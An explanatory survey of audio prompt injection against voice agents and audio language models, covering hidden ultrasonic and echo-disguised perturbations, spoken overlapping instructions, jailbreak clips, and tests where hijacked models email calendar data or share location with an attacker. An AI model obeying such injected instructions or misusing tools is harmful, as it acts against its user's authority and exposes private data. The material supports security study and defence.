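# Audio Prompt Injection Against Voice Assistants and Voice Agents

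## How prompt injection works when the input is sound

Audio prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that process sound. Someone other than the user puts instructions into a recording, a phone call, a video's soundtrack or the speech in a room, and the system carries them out as though the user had given them. The targets are voice agents, which listen to speech and can act through tools such as email or a calendar, and audio LLMs, which are language models that take sound as direct input. The attack developed from prompt injection in text and from older hidden-command attacks on assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Most research on audio prompt injection dates from 2025 and 2026.

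### A meeting recording, step by step

Suppose Ana missed a project meeting and asks her assistant to summarize the recording. In the recording, her colleague Ben says that the assistant should email the slides to the whole team. Ben may mean no harm; perhaps he is thinking of his own assistant. Ana's assistant should mention Ben's request in the summary, but it might instead act on the request and send the email from Ana's account.

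Many assistants would handle this with a cascaded pipeline, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model reads it. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of meeting automation in automotive engineering, describes a working pipeline in which the open-source recogniser Whisper transcribes the recording and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the summary. Ordinary software assembles the prompt between those two steps. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of systems for understanding meetings, includes the template it used with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The template begins with a sentence telling the model that it is generating a meeting summary, followed by a block of context, the label "TRANSCRIPT:" and the transcript.

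In that template, only a colon separates the request from Ben's remark, and the model receives both as plain English in a single run of text. Training may have taught the model to treat whatever follows such a label as material rather than instructions, and it usually will, but training doesn't guarantee this. A developer can't simply strip out sentences that sound like orders, because some tasks depend on them. Another template in *OSynth* has the model extract every action item from the meeting, and Ben's request is an action item.

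Neither of these summarisers has an email tool, so the worst Ben could do is distort the summary. The distortion can spread, though, because *AutoMeet* also includes a chatbot that searches old summaries and adds the relevant ones to its prompt. The email becomes possible once the model that reads the transcript can also send mail.

An audio LLM processes sound without first transcribing it. According to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some designs convert sound into discrete tokens that are added to the model's vocabulary, others project continuous acoustic features into the space the model uses for text, and a few do both. In every case, Ana's typed request and Ben's voice end up in one input sequence. If Ana speaks her request instead of typing it, both the instruction and the data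 arrive as audio.

Neither design is clearly safer. According to *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a cascade produces intermediate outputs that a developer can inspect but loses prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) and overlap between speakers, while an integrated model can keep those cues but its internal decisions are harder to see. In Ana's case, the cascade leaves a written line that somebody can later find in a log. If the transcript has no speaker names, though, the text model has little information to distinguish Ben from Ana. The audio LLM receives two different voices but may not use the difference between them.

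### From text to sound

In text, this attack is called indirect prompt injection. A third party plants instructions in content that the model processes for the user. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated it in 2025 with a calendar invitation or email sent by the attacker. When the user later asks a Gemini-powered assistant about upcoming events, the assistant reads the invitation into its context, and appliances in the user's home switch on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the model treating all text in its context as equally authoritative, so that data can act as an instruction. Security engineers call a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of an outsider who has none a confused deputy. On this account, filtering out malicious text does not address the cause, and a designer should also ask which powers untrusted content can trigger.

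An early prompt injection involving audio content reached the model as text. In May 2023 the developer Simon Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, pointed to a video whose transcript ended with a deliberate injection against a ChatGPT plugin that summarised videos. Live sound lacks some of the features that make text easier to work with.

A web page or an email reaches the software as a separate object with a known source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, relies on this separation. Quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs and multimodal data have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. The August 2026 update described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to this rule. The rule works well for an uploaded recording but poorly for a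 live microphone, because the user's own request is also audio. A voice product has to give authority to some of the speech in the stream, so it needs a way to decide which. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, so the rule is an aim even for uploads.

The microphone also picks up everyone nearby. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of audio agents on phones, in cars and in homes, calls this shared acoustic exposure. Detecting speech does not establish who spoke, whom they were addressing, or whether they had the right to give orders. Transcription can make these things harder to determine because it drops the speaker's identity and manner of speaking. The survey cites one design, SELMA, that tries to detect speech directed at the device while the audio is still available, rather than leaving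 the text model to infer it later.

Finally, models can respond to differences in sound that people barely notice or miss entirely. An attacker can use this to compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a sound that alters the model's output. Chen and colleagues disguise theirs as the natural echo of a room. Ana could listen to the whole recording before uploading it and hear nothing wrong.

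### Who attacks, and what they control

Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. By Willison's definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training. In a room with a microphone, the joining can happen in the air before any software runs.

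Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from injection by the attacker's position, a test that is easier to apply to sound. A jailbreaker is the user and controls the entire input. An injector is a third party who controls only the audio data, cannot see or choose the user's request, and must avoid alarming a user who may be listening. (They class jailbreaks as "direct prompt injection", while Willison keeps the terms separate, but this is only a difference in labels.) The attacker's position matters for defence because training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against injection. A hijacked model can send an email its user never wanted without violating any content policy.

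In the simplest case, the attacker prepares a song, a podcast or a recorded conversation, and the user uploads it to the model. Chen and colleagues note that self-hosted agents can also fetch media from web pages and chat messages on their own, so the owner may never play the file.

Background speech gives the attacker less control. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) defines a setting in which malicious spoken instructions overlap with the user's ongoing request. This is still injection, but the attacker cannot control what the user says, has to time the instructions to overlap with the request, and risks discovery if the speech is audible.

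Meetings are an intermediate case, because each participant has a legitimate place in the audio but is not the user of everyone else's notetaker. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) describes a mild form of influence in which participants tailor their speech to the AI summariser by using phrases such as "key takeaway", keeping statements short, repeating them, and speaking early or at transitions. "Manipulation" seems a better word for this than "injection". It looks like injection by the attacker test, since a third party controls only the data, but nobody has issued a command. Ben's remark about the slides is different because it can trigger an action that Ana never requested.

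Phone calls fit the test least well. A customer who rings a company's voice agent is its user, so a caller who tries to trick it is more like a jailbreaker than like Ben. But the caller's authority is limited. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Developers outrank users, and the company that runs the phone line is in the developer's position. In one example from the OpenAI specification, a shop assistant's developer has ruled out free shipping, but the customer's stored preferences tell the assistant to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should refuse the free shipping and still follow a harmless preference about how to sign off. In another example, a customer orders a car salesbot to ignore its instructions and sell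 a car for one dollar. Both customers may be who they appear to be and may be talking to the right agent, but they aren't entitled to what they ask for.

*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested this situation with simulated banking, IT support and logistics lines. GPT-4o played the hostile caller, and a language model judged from transcripts whether the agent had complied. Some agents could read customer records directly, and others could only send queries through an intermediate layer. The intermediate layer eliminated successful authentication bypass and leaks of private data, but callers could still talk agents into exceeding their privileges, wasting resources, or accepting false policies as company rules.

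The classification reverses when the assistant places the call. If it phones a restaurant for its user, the person who answers is a third party, so any instructions that person slips into the conversation fully count as audio prompt injection.

### A formal statement of the failure

Wang and colleagues put the problem of authority into three lines. The first covers what the system infers from what it hears:

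$$(\hat{s}, \hat{d}) = G(x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the sound that reaches the system and $c$ is the context of the interaction. $G$ is whatever process infers the source of the speech, $\hat{s}$, and the intended addressee, $\hat{d}$. The second line is the decision that the system bases on those two guesses:

$$\hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c)$$

The requested operation, such as sending an email, is $u$. $P$ is the authorisation policy, which returns 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "not allowed". The third line gives the decision that the same policy would reach if it knew the real source, $s^{*}$, and the real addressee, $d^{*}$:

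$$a^{*} = P(s^{*}, d^{*}, u, c)$$

A security failure occurs when $\hat{a} = 1$ while $a^{*} = 0$, meaning the system authorises an action that the true speaker and addressee would not justify.

In the meeting example, $u$ is the email and $s^{*}$ is Ben. Suppose the policy lets only Ana send mail from her account, so $a^{*} = 0$. If the system attributes Ben's sentence to Ana, $\hat{a} = 1$ and the email goes out. The same failure can occur when Ana says to a colleague in the room, "send them the slides", and the system takes the remark as meant for it. Here the system identifies the speaker correctly but mistakes the addressee. A voice match alone therefore cannot establish addressedness, which is whether someone entitled to instruct the assistant directed the utterance at it.

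However, the definition misses some failures. The same policy $P$ appears in the second and third lines, so $\hat{a}$ equals $a^{*}$ whenever the system identifies the speaker and addressee correctly, and no failure can occur. This excludes cases where the agent correctly identifies a caller who then persuades it to break company rules, or where a model correctly identifies Ben as the speaker and sends the email anyway. To cover those cases, the second line would need the policy the system actually applies, which for a language model may exist only in its trained behaviour. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied voice spoofing, speaker selection and indirect injection separately, with few tests that follow a sound from its source to an action.

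### Hidden commands before language models

Voice assistants followed commands from unauthorized sources long before they contained language models. In April 2017, a Burger King television advertisement ended with a question addressed to Google Home speakers, and speakers in viewers' homes responded by reading out an online encyclopedia entry about the burger. The advertisement did not need to hide the question from listeners. According to *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021), Alexa lacked any voice-based authentication, so any voice in the home that used the wake word could command it.

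Other attacks were designed to conceal the command. Researchers had already shown that speech recognisers could understand distorted commands that people could not, although people could still hear the noise. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made spoken commands inaudible by placing them on an ultrasonic carrier, above the range of human hearing. Because a microphone is not perfectly linear, its output includes a component proportional to the square of its input, and that component recreates the original speech at ordinary frequencies inside the hardware. Filters then remove the ultrasound and leave the command.

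The team tested 16 device models, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi. They started a FaceTime call, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated the car's navigation. Each attack worked on at least one recognition system, though not necessarily on all of them. The attacker needed a loudspeaker near the device. The same month, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported high success rates against an Android phone more than three metres away and an Echo more than two metres away. Siri checked that the wake phrase was in the owner's voice, but Zhang and colleagues note that after activation such systems typically accepted commands from anyone.

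*Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) used guitar-like background music composed to keep Alexa from recognising its wake word. Played through the air, the music cut a real device's F1 score, a measure that combines missed wake words and false alarms, from 92.5% to 11.0%. Ordinary music at the same volume lowered the score less. This was a denial-of-service attack, as the music gave Alexa no command. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) found that an Echo would obey commands in audio it was itself playing, which could let an attacker place calls, buy items or operate lights and door locks.

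A hijacked assistant could already open a door in 2022, so the physical consequences did not begin with language models. Language models changed what an attacker can ask for. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues describe, the manufacturer defined the acceptable commands and their actions in advance. A tool-using model interprets free phrasing and can chain several tools, so one injected instruction may lead it to look something up in private files and then send the result elsewhere. It also accepts sound as material to analyze. In 2017, a recording that Ana submitted for summary could not have reached Siri's command interpreter, whatever Ben said in it.

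## Laboratory tests on audio files

Most research on audio prompt injection uses audio files. A researcher edits a recording, submits it to a model with a request that stands in for the user's, and reads the reply. The sound never passes through a loudspeaker or a microphone. The simplest edit is to splice in a voice giving an instruction, which takes only basic audio editing skills. The harder method is to compute a change to the recording that a listener would not recognise as speech.

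### Instructions spoken aloud

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) compared five models in four scenarios. In each, the model received a typed request and a recording containing both the user's material and the attacker's addition.

The scenario closest to Ana's meeting is the "instruction following attack". A synthetic voice read an extract from a research abstract, and the user typed a question about it, but the recording also contained a different spoken question. The attack succeeded if the model answered the spoken question. In a second scenario, background noise misled a model into placing a conversation in a bathroom instead of an office, because the recording included a toilet flush. A third scenario added sexist generalisations to a recording before the user asked about the speaker's competence. In the last, the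 model scored clips for emotion or sound quality, and an inserted voice claimed that the clip was the benchmark for the top score.

The toilet flush is not prompt injection, since it contains no instruction. A model that uses the sound to predict "bathroom" is arguably working as intended.

For the spoken questions and the background noise, the team reported a defence success rate, the share of attacks that failed. For the biased remarks, they scored replies for harmlessness and consistency, with and without the injection, and computed a context robustness score:

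$$\mathrm{CRS} = \frac{1}{1 + |\bar{s}_b - \bar{s}_i| + |\sigma_b - \sigma_i|}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ its variance, with $b$ for the benign recordings and $i$ for the injected ones. If the injection changes nothing, the result is 1. The judgement robustness index for the marking tasks also has a maximum of 1. It divides the shift that the injection causes in the marks of bad clips by the normal gap between good and bad clips, with an adjustment for statistical significance, and subtracts the result from 1.

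These are the scores without any defensive instructions in the prompt. Higher means more resistant.

| Model | Spoken question | Background noise | Biased remark | Emotion marks | Sound-quality marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 3% | 26% | 0.99 | not available | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 32% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| SALMONN | 48% | 64% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
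| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 19% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

The spoken question succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio-preview 97 times in 100, but the biased remarks barely affected it. No model resisted every attack. SALMONN's near-perfect marks do not by themselves show resistance, because a model that gave every clip the same mark would also score 1. Similarly, a model that cannot follow spoken instructions at all would get a perfect defence rate. Hou and colleagues found that models which follow instructions well tended to resist injection less, and that models with better safety scores resisted more, but each trend is based on only five models.

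The position of the injected speech affected the attack, but not consistently enough for an attacker to rely on it. The paper's abstract emphasizes the beginning of the recording. In the detailed results, one position worked better across models in the spoken-question and emotion tests, but other scenarios showed no general pattern. The team also added a phrase telling the model to ignore everything else. The phrase did more damage before the injected speech than after it, and it lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by over 10%. Speeding up the injected voice weakened the attack on most models.

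GPT-4o-audio-preview's 97% is less alarming than it sounds, because the injected questions were harmless and on topic, and nothing marked them as coming from somebody other than the user. Getting a model to call a tool is a harder test. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) planted tool-call instructions in documents, then supplied each document as either text or synthetic speech. The attack success rate was 27.3% for text and 1.3% for speech on GPT-Audio Mini, and 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Both models could still answer most questions about the spoken documents, so failure to understand the speech does not explain the drop.

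The team attributes the gap to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples and to treat other inputs as material to describe or transcribe. Some of the attack templates also imitate the written markers that separate parts of a prompt. These markers may be less effective when read aloud, which could explain part of the gap. Still, *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For questions about what a video showed, misleading speech succeeded 24% of the time and misleading text in the prompt succeeded 59% of the time. The most effective channel varied between models.

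If the training explanation is right, this protection could disappear, because developers have good reason to train voice agents to follow spoken instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, the team fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions written in pictures, and injections delivered as pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 points more often. The team did not run the equivalent experiment with speech.

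### Signals hidden in the recording

A user may notice a spoken instruction. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presented the first proof of concept for an attack using a signal that contains no audible command. The audio attack targeted PandaGPT, an open chatbot that accepts several kinds of input.

The team first tried two simpler methods, and both failed. Adding a spoken prompt to the recording did not work on PandaGPT. The team also could not find a sound whose internal representation matched that of a written instruction, partly because PandaGPT compresses an entire clip into the space it uses for a single text token.

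In the attack that worked, the attacker first chooses a sentence, then computes an adversarial perturbation that makes the model likely to answer with that sentence when a user asks about the clip. Computing the perturbation requires white-box access to the model.

The team used this in two ways. In a forced-output attack, the planted sentence is the whole payload. When the user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound, it replied with a phishing message. In dialogue poisoning, the planted sentence is an instruction, worded as though the model had decided to follow it. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation again before each new reply, so a recording that controls one reply can steer every reply after it. PandaGPT mentioned Italy in its later answers while still discussing the sound.

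Neither attack was stealthy, because the user could read the planted instruction in the first reply and the team put no limit on how much they altered the sound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues published example conversations without success rates, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

The earlier attacks also fitted each perturbation to one recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a short burst of sound that works when placed before almost any speech. One version makes the model return nothing. With a long enough burst, it worked on Qwen2-Audio for nearly every recording in the main English test set.

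Another version overrides the typed request. The researchers asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, but the burst made it transcribe the speech in English instead. They report success above 95% for muting and overriding together. For overriding, the figure comes from a language detector, which put the output at about 96% English with the burst and 17.5% without it. The transcripts were also accurate, with a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when the researchers explicitly asked for a transcript. The burst worked just as well against a request to translate into Chinese, although its training had not included Chinese.

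"Override" slightly overstates the effect, though. When Ma and colleagues asked for the speaker's gender with an answer in French, Qwen2-Audio answered in English but still got the gender right 91.5% of the time, so the burst changed the language without disrupting the task. A variant trained on human transcripts disrupted the task as well, and accuracy dropped to 55.6%. Both versions push a model towards a task it already performs. Ma and colleagues did not show that the burst could carry an arbitrary instruction, such as one to email the slides to the team.

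An audio burst can affect some speakers far more than others. One version silenced 92.2% of women's recordings but only 14.7% of men's. A deployed service with that fault would look biased, and its operator might search the training data for the cause.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes WhisperInject, a 2025 method that adds hidden signals to a harmless clip, such as a question about the weather, so that the model produces content it was trained to refuse. The goal is a jailbreak, although a third party could distribute the clip. Average success on five open models was 60–78%. The measured rate depends heavily on how attempts are graded. On one benchmark, one grading method counted 46% of attempts as successes and another counted 75%.

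### AudioHijack

The most thorough of these studies is Chen and colleagues' April 2026 work on a method they call AudioHijack. Like the 2023 proof of concept, AudioHijack forces the model to begin its reply with words the attacker chose. The earlier work left three problems open.

The attacker cannot see the user's request, so a signal computed for "describe this sound" may fail when the user wants a transcript. Chen and colleagues link these failures to attention, the weighting that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. When an attack failed, the user's request had drawn weight away from the altered audio. AudioHijack therefore computes each signal against many sample requests at once and penalises signals that attract too little attention.

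Models also differ in how they represent sound. To compute a signal, the attacker has to trace backwards through the model to find how a tiny change in the recording would affect the reply. This is straightforward when the model uses continuous features. Converting sound into discrete tokens interrupts the trace, because the model matches each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and a tiny change usually doesn't alter the match. AudioHijack uses a smooth approximation of this matching step for the backward trace and the real step to produce the reply.

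Finally, a user who hears the audio may notice the changes. Conventional perturbations add what sounds like electronic noise, which AudioHijack avoids by imitating room echo. Its clips scored 3.16 on PESQ, a computed estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. The better of two additive methods scored 2.23. Music concealed the changes especially well.

The claim that people cannot perceive the attack is weaker than it appears from those numbers. No human listeners took part in the experiments. The team also compared the altered clips with an echoing copy of the original rather than with the original, so the score does not measure any change the echo causes. A listener might well notice that a recording sounds as if it came from a bigger room, but may or may not find that suspicious.

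The team attacked 13 open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nine of these use continuous features, three use discrete tokens and one combines the two. There were six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to hear nothing
- refusing a harmless request
- stating a falsehood
- passing on a phishing link
- adopting a persona
- misusing a tool

For the five kinds that need no tools, the researchers wrote ten target replies and tested each on every model with 100 requests they had not used to compute the signal, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether the replies showed the intended misbehaviour. Average success ranged from 84% to 94% for these five kinds, and from 79% to 96% when the tool tests are included.

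SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, whereas the other two token-based models have more than 16,300. A smaller vocabulary gives the attacker fewer ways to change the result. This resistance looks like a side effect of an older, coarser design that developers would not want to copy. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni resisted differently, sometimes stating the planted falsehood and then correcting it.

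In an ablation, the team removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. On Voxtral-Mini, signals computed for a single pair of requests succeeded on unseen requests only 18–65% of the time, while signals computed across many requests stayed above 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 points to the success rate of single-pair signals but only 1 to 14 points to that of many-request signals, so most of the improvement came from using varied requests. With just 20 sample requests, success remained above 64%.

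For Ana's meeting, this is the most worrying result in the study, because a hostile participant would not need to guess what she will ask her assistant. However, the attack succeeded less often on longer recordings, which would help her. The main tests used 15-second clips. In a separate test, the team altered 15 seconds of longer business recordings and tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, claim that it could hear nothing. This worked 97% of the time with one-minute recordings, 76% with five-minute recordings and 58% with ten-minute recordings. Altering 30 seconds raised the ten-minute figure to 89%. The researchers' hardware could not handle longer recordings, so they did not test an hour-long meeting. They also did not test other models or other misbehaviours at these lengths.

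### From a hijacked reply to an action

Three of the 13 models can use tools. Chen and colleagues gave them a web search, a file downloader, a calendar and an email function, then tried to trigger each unauthorised action. They calculated success as a product of three proportions:

$$\text{success} = P_i \times P_s \times P_e$$

$P_i$ is the share of trials in which the model invoked the tool. $P_s$ is the share of those invocations with correct syntax, and $P_e$ is the share of the syntactically correct invocations that ran with the right tool name and arguments.

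The most ambitious attack told the model to list the user's calendar events and email them to the attacker. For Voxtral-Mini, the calculation is

$$0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.59$$

Out of 100 attempts, about 63 led to the tool calls, 61 of these had valid syntax, and 59 did what the attacker wanted. Almost all the failed attempts led to no tool call. The audio itself usually worked, since the planted sentence had appeared in 89% of the replies, but the attack often failed because Voxtral-Mini asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

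The test counts such a question as a failed attack, but a real user might say yes, especially one who had just been discussing meetings. Voxtral-Mini tended to ask the question, but nobody had built it in as a safeguard. The same attack succeeded more often on the other two models, at 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 95% on Ultravox-v5. For single actions such as a search or a download, Voxtral-Mini complied 89–96% of the time.

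These percentages also depend on the four tools that the researchers defined. An email function that can write only to the user's existing contacts would block this theft even if the audio had completely hijacked the model. A product with broader permissions could do more damage than the test allowed. Wang and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that attack chains from speech to a consequential action remain insufficiently evaluated. This test does little to fill that gap because it covered only three small models and four made-up tools.

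### How much the attacker must know

The hidden-signal attacks described so far all rely on white-box access. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that many companies publish their audio models or closely related ones. However, Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks on speech models succeeded 90% of the time with white-box access and 10% without it.

An audio LLM usually has an encoder, which turns sound into internal features, and a language model, which processes them. Companies often attach an open-source encoder to a private language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), without using the language model's parameters, computed a signal that makes the encoder's output for any speech resemble its output for the attacker's phrase.

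Ziv and colleagues tried a wake phrase, an order to unlock a door and a threat to delete data. They counted an attack as successful if the model's transcription matched the phrase exactly. Average success ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the phrase, across recordings from speakers not used to develop the signal. The model was not connected to a door. They tested only Qwen2-Audio, so their results do not establish that one signal would work on several products that share an encoder.

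Attacks that carry over to unrelated models would be a bigger threat. Chen and colleagues got some of their files to work on commercial services running close relatives of the models they had attacked, but they describe transfer between model families as insufficient. In their main tests, the model received each file unaltered. A video platform would compress the file first, and playing it through a loudspeaker would add the room's echoes to the faint ones that make up the signal.

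## Tests through the air and on commercial products

To reach a voice agent in a room, an attacker's sound has to leave a loudspeaker, cross the air and enter a microphone, and every step changes it. A simple model of what the agent receives is

$$y(t) = (h * x)(t) + u(t) + n(t)$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's sound, $u$ is the user's speech, $n$ is background noise, and $h$ is the combined effect of the loudspeaker, room and microphone. The asterisk denotes convolution, which adds together delayed and rescaled copies of the sound. Small speakers lose low notes, walls add echoes, and phones filter what their microphones pick up. The attacker rarely knows $h$ or the moment recording will begin in advance.

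Ordinary speech survives all this, which is why people can talk to a phone from across a kitchen. A computed perturbation is more fragile because it depends on fine detail in the waveform. Sound near the upper limit of hearing is even harder to deliver. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that air absorbs it strongly, consumer hardware reproduces it unevenly, and small changes in position or angle alter what arrives. At 20 kHz a sound wave is only about 1.7 centimetres long, so moving the phone by a centimetre can make two echoes that reinforced each other cancel instead.

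### Getting a model to write a sentence

In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2026, first released in 2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested the same white-box attack on Qwen2-Audio, both by playing the audio through the air and by feeding it directly to the model. They computed short bursts of noise meant to make the model write one of three sentences: the greeting "Hey Qwen", a request to delete calendar events, or a request to send money.

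When given to Qwen2-Audio as audio files, the noise bursts succeeded in all 12 combinations of sentence, length and loudness. Success meant that the model's output contained the target sentence word for word. The model had no calendar or payment tool, and it received only the noise, without a competing user request. Money would move only if another component treated the model's output as a command. The team acknowledges that the test did not include real wake-word detection or password checks.

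For the over-the-air test, the researchers played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed without allowing for playback never produced the target. Allowing for shifts in timing and for background noise made no difference. Success reached 70% when they allowed for shifts in timing and missing frequencies, and 100% when they allowed for background noise as well. An attacker who expects the distortion from playback can therefore compensate for it. Even with a system instruction to ignore background noise, the model still wrote "Hey Qwen" every time. Each percentage comes from only ten outputs, with one laptop, one phone and one model.

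The team also played recordings of other people's speech along with noise designed to spoil the transcription. In one example from the 2025 preprint, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" was transcribed as "Peter, look at the front of this dino." This attack is sabotage rather than injection because it gives the model no instruction.

### Talking over the user

In July 2026, *Piggybacking on Perception* added the user's voice to the test. The team paired 200 ordinary requests with 200 malicious ones, mixed each pair into overlapping audio, and gave it to 11 models. The models had access to more than 50 simulated tools in a sandbox. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge from the responses and tool calls whose instruction each model had followed. Calling a simulated tool is closer to a real action than writing a sentence is, but the test involved no real accounts or devices.

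The attackers had no access to the models' parameters. They tried ten ways of disguising a spoken instruction, ranging from ultrasound to whispering, and averaged 49% success. Translating the instruction into a foreign language worked 72% of the time, while whispering it worked 6% of the time. The ultrasonic method did best, at 82%, but that figure needs some caution because the method depends on the physics of a microphone, and the team mixed these samples digitally, which omits $h$.

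The team also measured how often each model completed the user's request, with and without an attack:

| Model | Attack success | Request completed, no attack | Request completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 93% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 82% | 37% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56% | 80% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56% | 82% | 26% |
| Fun-Audio | 53% | 88% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 66% | 23% |
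| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 50% | 83% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45% | 94% | 35% |
| MiMo-Audio | 44% | 67% | 13% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 33% | 62% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27% | 42% | 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looks like the safest model partly because it completed only 42% of ordinary requests, and attacks on it often failed for the same reasons that those requests did. The team suggests that better acoustic encoders make advanced models more sensitive to adversarial sound, a pattern it calls a capability paradox.

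The table supports part of this. The correlation between attack success and performance without an attack is about 0.79 across all 11 models, but only about 0.03 among the seven that completed at least 79% of ordinary requests. Qwen3-Omni-Flash performed best without an attack, yet attacks on it succeeded less often than average. A model must be able to understand speech and follow instructions for these attacks to work, but these results do not show that competence beyond that level adds risk.

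The results for individual attacks give better evidence for the hearing explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model to each of the five methods that were hardest for the models to follow. It followed 16% of the whispered instructions, about twice the rate of the next model, and 26% of those with an inverted frequency spectrum, against 11.5% for the next model. Perhaps it could make out speech that the others missed. But the study did not test the encoders separately, and completing a request also takes reasoning and correct use of tools.

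Most attacks also disrupted the user's request. On average, the models completed 76% of requests without an attack and 25% with one, so a user would often have noticed the problem. The worrying cases are those where the model obeys both the attacker and the user. For Gemini 3 Pro, the attacker's success rate and the user's completion rate under attack add up to 110%, so both must have succeeded in at least 10% of runs.

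### Distance, listeners and a real phone

The same team then tested with loudspeakers and microphones. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle. An attacker that close might be noticed by the owner.

Foreign-language instructions worked at greater distances. The team tried them on three other models at two, three, four and five metres, and they succeeded in 10 of the 12 cases. On one model they failed at three metres but worked at four and five, which suggests that chance mattered as much as distance. The ultrasonic attacks weakened more noticeably with distance.

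In the listener test, the team injected commands while 20 volunteers from the laboratory asked about the weather and a travel route on a Doubao AI Smartphone, which is built around ByteDance's Doubao assistant. The volunteers did not know the timing or form of the attacks. Inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few people noticed them. Participants often noticed the pulsed sounds. They also heard the instructions in dialect but often did not understand them, which may be enough for an attacker in a busy café.

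In one demonstration, the phone turned on live location sharing in a map application and texted the link to the attacker. Among the audio tests discussed here, this is the clearest case of an injected sound causing a commercial device to do something harmful. However, it is a single demonstration, and the inaudible version required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker, which an attacker would have to hide. The team reported its findings to Doubao and Qwen but does not claim that either vendor confirmed or fixed the problem.

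Ordinary loudspeakers may be enough to deliver a hidden message. Ling and colleagues measured how microphones distort speech sent on a near-ultrasonic carrier, corrected for the distortion in advance, and played the signal from a consumer loudspeaker. The results barely changed at distances of one to four metres. When 32 listeners guessed whether a hidden message was present, their accuracy was 48–53%, which is about chance.

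This was a jailbreak study. The hidden speech contained requests for prohibited content, and on Grok-4 the score for not refusing was 0.78 out of 1 at one metre. Grok-4 received only text, which the researchers produced by transcribing each recording with a cloud service. The study is therefore less informative about any finished voice assistant, but arguably more so about cascaded pipelines in general. With office, street, park or restaurant noise playing, the transcripts had word error rates of only 2–4%. A channel accurate enough to deliver a long jailbreak should also be able to deliver a short command to send an email. Ling and colleagues say that it could carry prompt injections, but they did not test one while a user's request was in progress.

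### Commercial models through an API

Chen and colleagues tested their echo-like AudioHijack signals on one model served by Microsoft and two served by Mistral. They reached the models through commercial APIs, interfaces that let other software send input and receive replies. They computed the signals on related models that are openly available, then sent 50 clips for each kind of misbehaviour.

| Service model | Tool misuse | Phishing link | False refusal |
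|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct | 58% | 67% | 98% |
| Mistral Voxtral-Mini-latest | 65% | 52% | 93% |
| Mistral Voxtral-Small-latest | 41% | 14% | 65% |

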